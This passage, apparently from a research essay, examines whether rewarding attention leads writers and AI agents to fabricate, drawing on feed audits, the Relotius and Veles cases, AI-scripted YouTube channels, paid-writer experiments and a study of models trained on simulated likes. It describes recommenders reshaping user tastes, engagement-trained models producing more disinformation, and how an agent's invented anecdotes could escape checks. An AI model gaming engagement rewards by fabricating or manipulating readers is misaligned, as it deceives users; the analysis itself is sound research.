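If the chronological feed is the base policy and the survey answers are the true reward, Twitter's ranking meets the *Correlated Proxies* definition of reward hacking for political tweets, but not for tweets overall.

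Milli and colleagues also tested a feed made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was happier than the algorithm's and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Because the ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, the test can't show how it would perform on all of a platform's posts.

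Asking readers what they want would be no better than counting likes at exposing a convincing fabrication. The survey covered emotions, politics and preferences, so the audit did not measure whether the tweets were true.

Three years later, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern on X when it compared the algorithmic For You feed with the chronological Following feed. For You had 32 percent more polarizing content and 39 percent more toxic content, with a margin of error from 14 to 70 percent for the toxicity figure. Toxic posts are rare, so the 39 percent increase is a rise from 3.9 percent of posts to about 5.4 percent. The increase was 80 percent for left-leaning users, and the audit found no significant effect for right-leaning users.

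In both audits, the algorithmic feed can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which the chronological feed leaves out. Some of the difference between the feeds may come from this wider pool of posts rather than from how the algorithm ranks them.

### When platforms change what they count

Platforms have often responded to bad results by changing the measure they rank by. In 2012, for example, YouTube switched from click rate to expected viewing time. Viewers click before they know what a video contains and keep watching after they find out, so ranking by viewing time penalizes empty videos with lurid thumbnails, but not invented stories that hold people until the end.

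In 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments and to exchanges between friends. It reasoned that people value conversation more than passive scrolling. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers described how publishers and political parties had shifted their posts toward outrage and sensationalism in response. Such posts drew many comments, and the ranking counted heated arguments as interactions too.

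Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that the problem on X lies in adding up reactions, whatever their weights. In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Consider two posts with made-up probabilities:

| Post | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts some discussion | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.205 |
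| Draws only quick reactions | 0% | 8% | 30% | 0.230 |

The second post ranks higher even though the algorithm predicts no replies to it. Li and Gao treat likes and retweets as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as signs of thought. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their collection about the 2024 American election, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement for tweets from low-credibility sources and 46 percent for tweets from high-credibility ones. If a ranking adds up all reactions, tweets from low-credibility sources can make up for having fewer replies by getting more likes.

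They then rebuilt the algorithm and simulated how tweets would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets and sometimes increased it. But in the simulation, a threshold that scaled down the score of any tweet predicted to draw too few replies and quotes moved exposure away from low-credibility tweets without reducing total engagement.

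Facebook's experience is a reason for caution about this proposal. The simulation applies new rules to the same tweets, but writers can change what they write once replies matter more. Replies also don't have to be thoughtful, so the story about the mother's photograph would probably attract enough condolences to pass the threshold easily.

We also can't learn much about anecdotes from Li and Gao's results, because they judged each tweet by the credibility of the website it linked to, and an agent's post about its own day has no link. They note that low-credibility tweets didn't necessarily get more engagement overall, which is another reason not to assume that falsehood always increases engagement.

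### Recommenders that change what users like

A recommender system can also raise engagement by changing its users' tastes. Suppose a user likes 30 out of every 100 varied posts. If shown melodramatic posts instead, the user would like only 20 of the first 100, but would then acquire a taste for them and like 50 of every 100 after that. A system that maximizes likes over the next 100 posts will choose variety. Over 300 posts, variety brings 90 likes and melodrama brings 20 + 50 + 50 = 120, so a system that maximizes the longer total will choose melodrama, even though the user initially preferred variety.

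A system can learn to change a user's tastes if its training gives it credit for likes that come much later, even if it doesn't represent those tastes explicitly. A system trained to predict the next reaction gets no such credit, although it could still change tastes by accident.

There is some evidence that recommendations influence preferences. Li and Gao cite research in which recommendations pulled consumers' own ratings toward the system's predictions. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over time the algorithm also affects what the chronological feed contains.

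Evidence for lasting changes in political attitudes is weaker. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election changed how some users' feeds were ranked and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties over up to three months. Milli and colleagues note that those experiments couldn't capture any effect ranking has by changing what people post. If engagement ranking had already led people to write angrier posts, users with a chronological feed would have seen those posts too.

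## Cases of people who invented stories for attention

Some people have responded to rewards for attention by inventing stories. Claas Relotius, a German magazine reporter, and the people who ran false-news sites from the Macedonian town of Veles did so without language models. More recently, a network of YouTube channels and the makers of AI-written dramas have used language models to produce invented stories cheaply. In those newer cases a person set the goal and decided what to publish, so they aren't evidence that an AI agent would choose to deceive anyone.

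### A reporter rewarded by editors and juries

In December 2018 the news magazine Der Spiegel revealed that Relotius had been falsifying articles for years. He had written or contributed to about 60 since 2014. The magazine set up a three-member commission, whose final report is *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Fehrle, a member of the commission, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that most of the texts had a kernel of truth, but almost all turned out to be incorrect or completely false. Columbia Journalism Review reported that staff who rechecked the articles distinguished details he had invented from those he had exaggerated and those they couldn't confirm.

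Relotius's success had little to do with clicks. He worked in a department devoted to reportage, long narrative articles that rely on what the reporter saw, and his rewards were his editors' admiration and a series of prizes. One editor wrote to him that he couldn't remember when a text had last affected him as much as "King's Children", an article about two young Syrians. The article also moved some readers to offer donations, according to DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* (2018). Less than three weeks before the magazine exposed him, Relotius won the German Reporter Award for best reportage for a story about a Syrian boy (DW, 2018).

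Ullrich Fichtner, the editor who had discovered Relotius, later admitted that editors who receive such a story are pleased rather than suspicious. In a passage quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, he wrote that editors pay more attention to craft, drama and language than to "whether it's actually true". Their approval was closer to the annotator rankings that Meta used to train its chat characters than to likes, because a few experienced readers judged how gripping a text was. Relotius also had to get past the department that checked every Der Spiegel article.

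One episode suggests that Relotius's articles were so appealing because he invented material. Dirk Kurbjuweit, a senior editor, assigned him an article, gave him people to contact and oversaw the work until it was finished. Kurbjuweit was disappointed with the result, and told the commission that it lacked a story and was "no real Relotius". A single dull article could have other causes, but this is what one would expect if Relotius had no more good stories than his colleagues when he was held to real sources.

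The commission couldn't establish why he did it, because he refused through his lawyer to speak to it. When Der Spiegel first made the case public, it quoted him as saying that he had acted out of fear of failure, and that the pressure grew as he became more successful. If that is true, each successful fabrication raised the standard for his next article. A reward that compares each post with the author's recent average, as in the Bluesky prototype Walter, could have a similar effect on an agent, because each successful post raises the average against which the next is measured.

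Fehrle argues that reportage tempts writers to arrange events for dramatic effect, then to embellish them and, in Relotius's case, to invent them. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that Relotius progressed gradually in this way. In 2013, before he wrote for Der Spiegel, Relotius quoted a dissident economist and gave his age as 46, but the real man of that name was over 70. In 2014 a Swiss magazine printed a correction to his piece about a Finnish hair salon and stopped working with him.

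There is better evidence that the milder practice was common. The commission gave examples of articles by other Der Spiegel writers that were not fraudulent but interpreted events or facts very generously to create drama. The magazine's leaders acknowledged that other newsrooms did this too.

Relotius worked hard to avoid exposure. He pointed fact-checkers toward trivial details and told them which passages they could skip, saying he had the information from the local police. When a claim was impossible to verify, he often said he had seen it himself or had read the files on the spot. The commission also documented his attempts to interfere with the online publication or English translation of six articles, which would have kept the articles from readers who knew the places and people in them.

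One of the six was about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota. His editors praised it for finally making clear what was going on in America. A resident, Michele Anderson, asked the magazine on Twitter why he had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction", but nobody at Der Spiegel noticed the tweet. In 2015, a reader had checked another article with a simple Google search and emailed the magazine a detailed list of errors. The secretaries forwarded the email to the editor-in-chief and the head of the department, but the commission found no sign that anyone replied.

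Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, caught Relotius after the magazine paired them for a story about the US-Mexico border. Moreno doubted Relotius's part, about a vigilante group hunting migrants, and tracked down the places and people himself. Some colleagues suspected Moreno of jealousy, and the magazine took weeks to believe him. Almost two weeks after receiving his first evidence, the department published a cover story on climate change in which Relotius had falsified three passages.

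### Websites that kept what paid

The operators of false news sites in Veles, Macedonia, depended directly on an audience for their income. Hughes and Waismel-Manor, in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, trace many of the most viral false posts of that year's presidential campaign to the small town. According to The World's *Kids in Macedonia made up and circulated many false news stories* (2016), each click earned a site's owner a fraction of a penny in advertising income, which could add up to a good living in a poor town.

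Several operators tried different subjects and stayed with the ones that earned the most. Some ran sites with dubious health advice. In *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a man named Arsov recalls that the brothers behind one operation briefly tried a site about cars, then found that politics did better, especially conservative politics. Arsov called himself a right-leaning libertarian, but he had also tried to enter the market for liberal content. Another operator, Mikhail, told CNN that he might sometimes post about Hillary Clinton or Bernie Sanders, "but I don't get paid enough for that", so he would post mostly about Donald Trump.

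This is trial and error guided by a reward, much like an agent that reads its like counts and adjusts its next post. But Hughes and Waismel-Manor found that many operators had taken a course from Mirko Ceselkoski, a self-taught social media expert in the town, so they didn't have to discover what worked alone. The two researchers enrolled in the online version themselves.

The operators compared cars with politics and one political side with the other. None of these accounts describes anyone testing a true conservative story against a false one, so the higher earnings don't show how much falsehood added. One story contained an invented quotation in which Clinton said that Trump should run for president. It drew more than 480,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, more than most scoops from leading American newspapers. But it was the most successful of a great many stories, and a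 true story can occasionally do as well.

A shortage of true material probably mattered here too. A young person in Veles had no access to American politicians and so had no chance of an honest scoop about them. The operators copied sensational stories from elsewhere and also made up their own.

After journalists, including Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News, drew public attention to the sites, Google suspended some operators' advertising accounts and Facebook blocked their pages. CNN found operators buying real Facebook accounts from children for €2 each and changing the names to sound more American. L, the loss from exposure, was small for anyone who could replace a banned account that cheaply, although losing an advertising account presumably hurt more.

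The money had more influence. *From Veles with clicks*, a later article about the town, reports that most operators lost interest in American politics because it had stopped paying. It explicitly rejects two other explanations, that the operators had become more ethical and that social networks had improved their security.

### Actors reading AI-written scripts

In 2026 a similar business appeared on YouTube, using American actors and scripts apparently written wholly or partly by language models. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced a network of channels to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose company, Virelox, hired people to pose as independent political commentators. Chan called them "ghost creators", and one of the company's advertisements offered $26 per video. The scripts mostly attacked Democratic politicians, and the videos drew more than 45 million views.

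Most claims in the videos concerned real events or real reporting. The worst distortions were often in the titles, which commonly combined a politician's name with a verb in capital letters such as "PANICS", "CRIES" or "HUMILIATED". Some of what the channels published was plainly false:

| What the channel published | What Tani found |
|---|---|
| New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, panics as Hilton closes hotels | The video never said that he was panicking and in fact claimed the opposite. |
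| Governor Kathy Hochul refuses to approve Mamdani's tax | Hochul has backed the tax. |
| The investment firm Citadel told its staff to "Go to Miami or Leave" | Citadel never said this. |
| The host "Omar" lives in New York or Canada | The actor said that he lives in Pennsylvania and called this a "white lie". |

The Hilton video was based on a news story, but its title gave a real person an emotion that nothing in the video supported. This fabrication is small and easy to repeat for any politician and any event. Other elements, including ominous music and the line "here's the part that should stop you cold", were sensational but not false.

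An earlier group of AI-narrated channels was less accurate. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026) describes a false report that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. President Trump shared the report in two clips. Other videos announced the closure of General Motors and Ford plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

Chan earned money when people watched, and he paid close attention to the numbers. Tani found a dashboard that tracked the network's videos and labeled several channels "anti-Dem". Chan also claimed to have tested a trick nine times, and he summed up the lesson as "manufacturing news > reporting news". The trick was to have 26 accounts post the same hashtag within ten minutes so that the algorithm would treat it as breaking news.

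Another host seems to have switched political content in response to falling demand. The man known as "Felmon" began on a channel that attacked Trump. As fewer of its videos became popular, the channel stopped posting, and a few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel attacking Democrats. But a hired actor may simply have found another job, and Chan denied any connection with the second channel.

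Chan described Virelox as an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts. After the investigation appeared, he called the coverage a "hit piece" and presented himself as having a political mission, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). If he was sincere about that mission, getting views was not his only goal.

It is also unclear how each false claim got into the videos. Someone may have asked for the invented Citadel quotation, for example, or it may only be the kind of fabrication the language model ordinarily produces, left in by careless editing. Telling these explanations apart would require the instructions given to the model and the drafts the company rejected.

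Viewers left more than 90,000 comments without exposing the network. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, became suspicious because the channels resembled each other. Seven accounts used the same line about the part that should stop you cold, ten channels and Chan's own channel used the same music, and some profiles linked to one another for no obvious reason.

YouTube terminated 20 channels after the investigation appeared, citing its rules against spam. TNW (2026) pointed out that the channels had not been removed for telling lies. A single channel with varied scripts might have told the same lies without attracting attention. Chan had earlier written that "no single issue will knock the tower down", even though 95 percent of his channels had disappeared in January.

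### Dramas with real names in them

In some AI-written stories, only the names are real. Semafor described a video in which the Texas congresswoman Jasmine Crockett confronts Elon Musk behind closed doors, gets two Supreme Court justices arrested and ends a rival's career. It appeared on the YouTube channel "Mr. Noah's Stories", one of many accounts that put public figures into long, overwritten political dramas.

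It isn't clear whether such a video counts as fabrication or as labeled fiction. The word "Stories" in the channel's name suggests that the events are invented. But Crockett, who had a few of the videos taken down, said she had been telling people that anything with an AI-generated voice is "probably a lie", which suggests that some people believed the videos.

She also said that the algorithm "loves my name", which would explain why so many accounts use it. Platforms sometimes pay for such material directly. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, found that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-made posts. These people learned to make the posts from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram, much as people in Veles had learned from Ceselkoski. By October 2026 the subject had become the American war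 against Iran, and Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, reported that content mills were making thousands of patriotic videos.

Invented stories written by AI have also got past professional editors. Tangermann reports in *Wired and Business Insider Accidentally Published AI-Generated Slop Articles* that Wired, Business Insider and other publications removed features by a "Margaux Blanchard" after suspicions arose that the stories were invented and AI-generated. The trade publication Press Gazette investigated the byline, and the supposed journalist appears to be fake. Relotius traveled for some of his stories and had to keep up the deception in person with colleagues. Someone who emails in articles under an invented name can avoid most of that work.

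When someone asks a language model to write a drama about a congresswoman and then posts it as news, the deception comes from the person, not the model. The earlier condition for when fabrication is worthwhile left out the effort of writing the story. A language model removes most of that effort, so even a story with a small expected audience may be worth inventing.

### The writers missing from these cases

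Journalists and investigators wrote about these people because their stories were false. They would have had no reason to write about a reporter who wanted a prize just as badly but found nothing interesting and handed in a dull article. Without a count of such reporters, we can't use these cases to estimate how often a reward for attention leads to fabrication.

Known cases also leave out anyone who was never caught. If 1,000 writers work under the same pressure, five scandals could mean that 10 of them invent stories and half get caught, or that 500 do and only 1 percent get caught. The number of scandals therefore doesn't show how many writers invent stories. Even knowing the true number wouldn't show whether the pressure was responsible, because some writers might invent stories without it.

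The Spiegel commission also followed up tips about writers other than Relotius, whose case had prompted its inquiry. It found only one more proven case of deliberate forgery, by a contributor who had published more than 40 texts with the magazine, two of them seriously falsified. This is some evidence that most reporters under similar pressure didn't invent their stories. But the commission hadn't finished checking every tip when it published its report, and only Relotius's articles received a complete review. Experiments that randomly assign writers to different rewards avoid this problem because they count the honest writers too.

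The cases are better evidence of how well checks catch fabrication. Der Spiegel had a fact-checking department and received several good warnings, yet Relotius kept inventing stories for years because people trusted him and much of his material rested on his word alone. The editors who published "Margaux Blanchard" also missed the problem before publication, and YouTube acted against Chan's network only after outsiders investigated it.

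These exposures also suggest that invented stories are more likely to go undetected when a lone writer varies them and describes only private events. Relotius was caught when he had to share a story with a second reporter, and Chan's network was caught when it reused scripts across channels. An agent posting about its own day could avoid both problems.

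## Experiments that paid writers for attention

Two experiments randomly assigned some writers a reward for attention and others a different reward. Rewards for attention changed the writers' topics and tone and reduced the amount of true information they passed on. Neither experiment found an increase in falsehood, but one checked the writing only against a source document, and the other didn't check facts.

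### A five-dollar tip for clicks

Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers through Fiverr, an online marketplace, for *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*. Each writer received one or two pages about each of four scientific studies, on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. The pages contained the study's abstract, a press release and a link to the full paper. For each study, the writers wrote a headline and a three-sentence summary for the general public, producing 595 summaries in all.

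The most common fee for the four summaries was $20. Serra-Garcia also offered a $5 tip, and the condition for earning it depended on the writer's group:

- **Information group:** a reader of one of the summaries answers questions about the study correctly.
- **Click group:** a reader chooses to read more about the study.
- **Sharing group:** a reader believes the summary would be among the most shared.

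The instructions also differed, calling for accurate information from the information group and "attention-grabbing, interesting captions" from the other two. The experiment therefore tests a goal and a payment together, and the payment was probably the weaker influence. Readers clicked on 20 percent of the information group's summaries and 25 percent of the click group's. At those rates, writing for clicks raised a writer's expected tip for the whole job from $1.00 to $1.25.

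To measure accuracy, two coders who didn't know which group each writer was in split each summary into pieces of information and compared each piece with the pages the writer had received. They counted a piece as accurate if it correctly reported something in those pages, and as inaccurate if it misreported something or left out an important part. They put anything the pages didn't mention in a third category.

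One of the studies used the records of 657,461 Danish children and found no association between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The claim that the researcher "diagnosed children with autism" was wrong because the researchers had diagnosed nobody. "Analyzed data from over 650,000 kids" counted as inaccurate because it left out the country and the years. A remark that readers must have heard rumors about vaccines and autism went into the third category because the pages didn't mention rumors.

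The table gives the average number of pieces per summary. It includes a parallel test in which a language model, GPT-3.5, did the writing.

| Writer and goal | Accurate | Inaccurate | Not in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, information | 4.3 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Freelancers, clicks | 3.7 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| Freelancers, sharing | 3.5 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| GPT-3.5, information | 5.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
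| GPT-3.5, clicks | 4.9 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, sharing | 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Freelancers who wrote for attention left out accurate information and replaced it with new material, while the number of pieces of inaccurate information hardly changed. That last estimate is imprecise, because the margin of error in the click group allows for an increase of up to about 50%, from 0.35 inaccurate pieces per summary to 0.52.

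Much of the lost information was about the researchers' methods. The style changed too. An exclamation mark appeared in 5 percent of the information group's summaries, compared with 28 percent in each of the other groups. Writers seeking attention also addressed the reader directly more often, with words such as "you" and "your".

Serra-Garcia prints three summaries of a study that linked refined carbohydrates to insomnia in postmenopausal women. The one from the information group reports who the subjects were. The one from the click group opens with "Could Your Dinner Be Keeping You Awake?" and recommends a light, protein-based snack before bed. It doesn't mention menopause, so any reader might think the advice applies to them.

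### How the coding would treat an invented story

The finding on inaccuracy is weaker evidence against fabrication than it appears, because the coders didn't check whether anything in the third category was true. If a writer had added a story about an aunt who gave up bread and slept through the night for the first time in years, the coders would have put it in that category, along with the harmless remark about rumors, because the source pages mention no aunt.

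Material from outside the source was also the category that grew, rising by 73 percent in the click group and roughly doubling in the sharing group. Most of it was probably not made up. Serra-Garcia describes it as content that often motivates the research or makes it relatable, and the coders' instructions give the example of a writer who reminds readers that people rock babies to sleep. But invented stories about relatives would have been counted in the same category, so the figures can't show whether writers fabricated any of it.

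Serra-Garcia also ran an analysis, not planned in advance, that comes closer to testing for falsehood. Coders looked for implications that the press release didn't contain, such as advice to change one's diet to sleep better when the study had found only a correlation. These appeared in 29 percent of the information group's summaries. The rate was 12 percentage points higher in the sharing group, a marginally significant difference after correcting for testing several outcomes, and 3 points higher in the click group, which could easily be chance.

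An unsupported implication is closer to exaggeration than to fabrication, since the study behind it is real. Still, the 29 percent is a useful base rate, because it shows how often writers went beyond the source even when their instructions asked for accuracy and their tip depended on informing someone.

### What readers clicked on and what they learned

Serra-Garcia then showed the freelancers' summaries to 3,743 people online. When readers could click for more information, they did so for 20 percent of the information group's summaries, 25 percent of the click group's and 24 percent of the sharing group's. The result for the sharing group is less certain because it appeared in only one of two versions of the experiment.

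Readers who saw only a summary, and could look at it while answering questions, got 57 percent of the answers right when the information group had written the summary. Scores were 5.5 points lower with the click group's summaries and 6.8 points lower with the sharing group's. The biggest drop was on questions about who or what the researchers had studied, where correct answers fell from 51 to 38 percent.

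Clicking made up for some of this. People who clicked read the same pages as the writers had and answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly. But at least three quarters of readers never clicked, so they had only the summary. Across all readers, with the text still in front of them, average knowledge fell by about 3 points for the click group and 6 for the sharing group.

Some readers also came away with false beliefs. Among readers who were wrong about a study's subjects, those who had read the attention-seeking summaries were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose an answer that made the subjects sound more like ordinary Americans than they were. In a separate experiment, people who had read the click group's summaries were somewhat more likely to think that doctors officially recommend behaviors such as sleeping in a rocking bed, which had been tested on 18 healthy young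 adults. The evidence for this difference was marginal.

Omission alone can cause such mistakes. One of the cancer studies found that a molecule in broccoli and similar vegetables slowed tumor growth in mice and human cells. A writer who leaves out the mice has said nothing false, but many readers will assume the study tested people.

### The same job for GPT-3.5

In early 2023, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by the time the paper appeared, wrote 360 summaries of the same studies. Serra-Garcia gave it no tip or feedback and varied only the request, asking for text that was informative, that would make readers want to read more, or that people would share on social media.

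When asked for shareable text, the model dropped 0.6 accurate pieces of information per summary, about as many as the freelancers writing for clicks, but added almost nothing from outside the source. Its summaries written to interest readers still raised the click rate by 5 points, as much as those freelancers' summaries did.

The one hint of a rise in inaccuracy came under the sharing request, where inaccurate pieces increased from 0.15 to 0.24 per summary. The relative increase is large, but the numbers are very small and the statistical evidence is weak. The category also includes incomplete statements, so the increase may reflect shorter summaries rather than errors.

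GPT-3.5 received no feedback on which summaries got clicks, so the test measures how a model responds to an instruction to seek attention, not what it learns from getting attention. The test also gave the model a text to summarize, so it had no need to invent anything, whereas an agent that has to find its own material might.

### Pay per click at a Kenyan news site

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a news site that bought local and national stories from freelancers across Kenya, who chose their own topics. From September 2017 to January 2018, 72 randomly chosen writers kept their usual fee of 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, for each published article. Another 74 were paid only according to how many people viewed each article.

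These writers earned nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views. An article with 800 views earned about 100 shillings, the same as the old fee, and each further thousand views added 12 shillings, so one with 5,000 views earned about 150 shillings. The scheme cut pay sharply for unpopular articles but raised it only modestly for very popular ones.

Pay per click increased a writer's daily page views by 107 percent and reduced the number of articles published by 74 percent. It raised views per article by about 3,900, while writers on the fixed fee averaged about 1,300 views per article. Writers paid per click reported spending 25 percent more time on their submissions. They earned 54 percent more per article but 49 percent less overall because they published fewer articles.

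Writers paid by the click also changed their subjects. The share of their articles about politics was 33 percentage points higher than the 35 percent among writers on the fixed fee, or nearly double. Their share of national stories was 19 points higher, at the expense of local ones. Competition may have widened the gap in political coverage, since editors often rejected articles that duplicated others. If the writers paid by the click submitted the big political stories first, the writers on the fixed fee had a reason to choose other subjects. The fixed-fee writers' share of political articles did fall during the experiment.

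The articles' body text became 58 percent more negative, based on counts of positive and negative words. Headlines contained 17 percent fewer positive words, but their use of negative words did not increase. A software measure of toxic language also rose, but from a level close to zero, and this result didn't hold up under stricter statistical tests.

Nobody in this experiment checked the articles against the facts. The closest measure of accuracy was a quality rating from 1 to 5, which editors gave each article without knowing how its writer was paid. They were supposed to consider accuracy, depth, impartiality and style together. Articles by writers paid per click were rated only 0.04 points lower on average, against a typical rating of 2.7, and the difference could be due to chance.

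That makes an obvious collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't tell us much about whether writers made things up. A single score can't separate accuracy from style, and an editor who only reads an article can't detect a plausible fabrication. Relotius's editors admired his fabricated stories. Falsehood wasn't among the Kenyan site's most common reasons for rejecting an article, which were that it was dull, plagiarized, too informal or too similar to another. *Media and Motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2017), the plan registered before the experiment, listed topic choice, bias and social media sharing as outcomes, but no check of facts.

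### Writing less as an alternative to inventing

The fall in output matters to the argument about a shortage of good true stories, because a writer who has nothing popular to report can write nothing instead of inventing something. Many of the Kenyan writers seem to have chosen to write nothing. Balbuzanov and colleagues attribute this largely to risk. They calculate that 27 percent of earlier articles would have earned nothing under the new scheme. Writers who had described themselves in a survey as cautious cut their output sharply, while those who liked taking risks hardly cut it.

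Dramatic true stories were also unusually easy to find. The country had just held a presidential election, which the Supreme Court annulled, and a second vote followed in October. The gain in total views was largest in the first three months, when this story was at its height. A writer paid by the click could earn well by covering it honestly.

The writers were bad at predicting how popular their articles would be, even though they could see the view count of everything they had published. Those on the fixed fee were off by an average of about 6,200 views, several times the views of a typical article. Pay per click didn't make the predictions more accurate. Writers found a profitable subject, but there is no sign that they learned to predict which individual stories would be popular.

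That people did not discover that a particular kind of embellishment attracts attention is only weak evidence that an optimized model would also miss it. A system that trains on thousands of posts could learn finer distinctions than people do.

### Sharing what one knows to be false

Experiments on sharing provide more direct evidence that people will give up accuracy for likes. *Beyond belief* (Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer, 2022) reports a pilot study and three preregistered experiments with 4,128 participants in total. Participants cared about accuracy, but they still knowingly shared conspiracy theories for social reasons, such as getting likes, and the feedback they received influenced what they shared.

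In an earlier version of the research, Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer's *Social Motives for Sharing Conspiracy Theories*, participants knew that factual news was more accurate than conspiracy theories but expected the conspiracy theories to bring them more social value. The paper contrasts this with research that attributes the spread of misinformation to inattention. A reminder to think about accuracy might stop someone who shares a false story carelessly, but it should do less for someone who knows the story is false and wants the likes.

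Likes can also promote falsehood when no one is trying to earn them. Nieman Lab's *Lots of visible likes and shares on social lead people to spread* (2020) describes research by Mihai Avram and colleagues in which people were more likely to share questionable content when it showed many likes and shares. They may have taken the high counts as a sign that the content was reliable.

Sharing a false story is probably easier than inventing one, because the story already exists and the person who shares it can blame whoever wrote it. These experiments show that some people will give up accuracy for approval when a false story is available, but not how many would write one themselves.

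### More attention leads to more posts

Attention also affects how much people post. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) studied two billion posts on Reddit, which doesn't pay its users, most of whom are anonymous. Users who had a post in the top fifth for upvotes, Reddit's version of likes, posted 183 percent more per day over the following month than users who hadn't. On TikTok the figure was 190 percent, though some users there could also hope for money.

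Because popular posts might come from people who were about to post more anyway, Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which about a thousand automated accounts left AI-written comments on randomly chosen posts. Three comments led the post's author to write 15 percent more posts in the next week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users disliked those comments more and accused the accounts of being bots more often.

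The first 20 upvotes raised output substantially, while the next 200 added comparatively little. Effects also vary between platforms. Srinivasan cites a Facebook experiment in which 10 percent more feedback caused people to create only 0.7 percent more posts.

These figures are relevant to the shortage of true stories, though they don't measure whether posts were true. If a popular post raises someone's output by 183 percent, anecdotes that would have lasted five weeks run out in less than two. The writer then has to publish duller posts, stop posting or make stories up.

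### Would the same restraint hold for an AI agent?

The freelancers omitted a lot but rarely contradicted their sources. Several features of their situation could explain this, but an AI agent would share only some of them.

Serra-Garcia chose studies that the New York Times had covered, so the writers already had material likely to interest the public. They could make a study more exciting without making anything up, for example by leaving out that it was done on mice. A language model that writes advertisements from a product description, or posts about news articles, is in much the same position, and GPT-3.5's behavior suggests that it would leave things out before it made things up. Leaving things out wouldn't help an agent writing about an hour spent sorting photographs, because the account would still be dull without the crash.

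Serra-Garcia, who was the client, could also check the summaries against the source pages, and she told the writers that she would read their work before approving it. The writers knew they were in a research study, which Serra-Garcia acknowledges may have made them more careful than people writing elsewhere.

Fear of the client can't be the whole explanation. Of 2,269 tweets about the same research, used for comparison, only about 4 percent misreported it, although no client was checking them. But 65 percent contained material from outside the source, and again nobody checked whether that material was true. People who tweet about a scientific paper may also be more careful than most.

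Whether an agent faces a similar check depends on its owner. Someone who automates an account to save time may never read the posts. A second program could compare each post with the agent's log and catch a false claim that a script ran for three days. It couldn't check a story about the owner's mother, because the log wouldn't cover her life.

A freelancer might not think an expected 25 cents worth lying for, but training can turn an equally small difference in reward into a large change in a model's behavior, as the earlier calculations showed. The small tip is therefore little reassurance about an agent trained on likes. The freelancers also did only one job and never learned which summaries had won clicks, so they could not adapt. They were more like an agent with fixed weights that is told to seek attention and writes its first few posts.

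Some of the restraint probably came from the writers themselves. Many people dislike lying, and professionals may have standards that a $5 tip won't change. A model's earlier training toward honesty could restrain it in the same way, and GPT-3.5 stayed closer to the source than the freelancers did. But reward training changes the model, so it could weaken that restraint.

The kind of writing also matters, and neither experiment involved personal stories. A better test would have people record the events of their day and then write a post about the day. Some would earn a fixed fee and others a payment for each like, and researchers could compare every post with the record. This design would suit an AI agent even better, because software can log everything the agent does.

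Finally, the Kenyan writers could choose to publish less, but an agent that has to post every hour can't unless its owner lets it skip hours when nothing interesting happened.

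## Language models trained to win a simulated audience

Training a language model on an audience's choices can change its writing habits, which an instruction to seek attention does not do. El and Zou trained two language models to win over simulated readers, then checked the models' posts for claims that went beyond the source. They report in the summary of their paper, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, that a 7.5 percent gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

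The second figure reflects a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts in one model. In the other model, the share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

### From a news article to a trained model

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, are small enough to fine-tune on one graphics processor in an hour or two. For the social media task, El and Zou used 1,024 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They instructed the model to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". Before each post, the model wrote out reasoning that readers didn't see. Twenty readers, all simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then chose between two posts, and the model trained on the winning post and its reasoning.

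After one pass through the winning posts, El and Zou tested the model on 1,024 other articles.

They also trained a second version of each model both to imitate the winning post and to predict what every reader had written about the two posts. Unlike votes, these comments may include readers' reasons for preferring a post. If several readers mention that they liked the concrete figures, the model can learn that figures appeal to readers.

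Each simulated reader had a short biography. Two examples in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The readers saw the posts but not the article, so they couldn't tell a correct number from an invented one. El and Zou point out that real users might do better because they can use outside knowledge to penalize fabrications.

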